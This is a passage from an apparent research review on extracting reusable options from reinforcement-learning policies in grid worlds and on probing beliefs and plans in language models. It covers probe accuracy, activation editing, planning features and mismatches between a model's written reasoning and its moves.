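where $|A|$ is the number of single actions, $|\Omega|$ is the number of options and $M$ is the smallest number of choices needed. With four actions and no options, a six-step solution costs $6 \times 4^6 = 24{,}576$ steps. If one option covers three of those steps and works twice in a row, the cost falls to $6 \times 5^2 = 150$. The program keeps adding the option that reduces this number most until no option reduces it further.

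Alikhasi and Lelis extracted options from agents that had learned to get past one wall in a 9-by-9 grid, then gave them to new agents in a 19-by-19 four-rooms grid. In the hardest of the three tasks, where the goal was two rooms away, only the agents with these options learned an optimal policy. In one example, the options reduced the number of choices from 39 to 10. Options made by looping the whole original policy helped less than those extracted from parts of the network.

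Some options are easier to name than others. In a second environment, the agent had to enter a sequence of four actions to move one cell. One extracted option produced complete sequences, such as those for moving down or right. Another lasted two actions. Running it twice could move the agent up, but it could also finish a move to the left and begin a move up. It was useful in many places because it didn't correspond to one particular movement.

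These units are options by definition, although they can start in any state and always stop after a set number of steps. However, the original agent may not have used them. In the original network, a neuron turns on and off as the state changes. The extracted option can hold that neuron on for the whole loop, so the option may produce behaviour that the original policy never did. The selection step also favours options that help with other tasks. The experiments show that researchers can build useful options from parts of ordinary policies. To show that the original agent relied on such an option, they would need to check, for example, that the same neurons stayed on or off throughout the corresponding stretch of its behaviour.

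### Beliefs and plans in language models

Language model studies from 2026 have mostly looked for beliefs and plans, not options. In the study closest to the experiments above, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the language model gpt-oss-20b move through a text version of a grid with a key, a locked door and a goal, and write out its reasoning before each move. Before the model began to reason, probes predicted with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open, even in states left out of the probes' training. The prompt included the whole grid and whether the model had the key, so the perfect score mainly shows that this information was available.

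In three of the failures, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Probes could read the state well from the model's activations, but editing those activations gave the researchers little control over its next action. Inserting written reasoning from a different decision worked much better, and the model's choice then followed the inserted text.

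Okcu and colleagues also used the state decoded by the probes to estimate how much value each action lost compared with the best action. The average loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, although the decoded state became less precise. The size of this improvement is uncertain because the action values came from a model that predicted only 29.2% of new actions correctly before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing.

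Failed edits don't prove that a network lacks a plan, because they may target the wrong part of the network. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) compared planning with factual recall in the same language model. Methods that act on directions in the residual stream worked for facts but all failed for planning, which depended on more specific features and on how the model moves information between words. The linear controllers that worked well for the ant may therefore not work in language models.

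*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found planning features in Qwen-3, a family of open models. Some features represented a word the model would write later, and these activated other features that worked backward from that word to prepare the text in between. Larger models planned more, but they did not use the same circuit for every task. The recovered unit is a single planned word, which is more like a subgoal than an option. If planning in language models is this piecemeal, a method that searches for a few reusable skills may find less than it did in the grid world.

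A language model's written plan cannot replace these measurements. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined a model trained by reinforcement learning to play noughts and crosses. In one game, the model wrote that a move would force its opponent to block and lead to a win. The move was the best one, but the same text described the board incorrectly. In another game, the model wrote that the board had two Os and one empty square, when it had one O and six empty squares, and it still chose the best move. The paper concludes that the model was probably responding to features of the prompt rather than searching through real positions.
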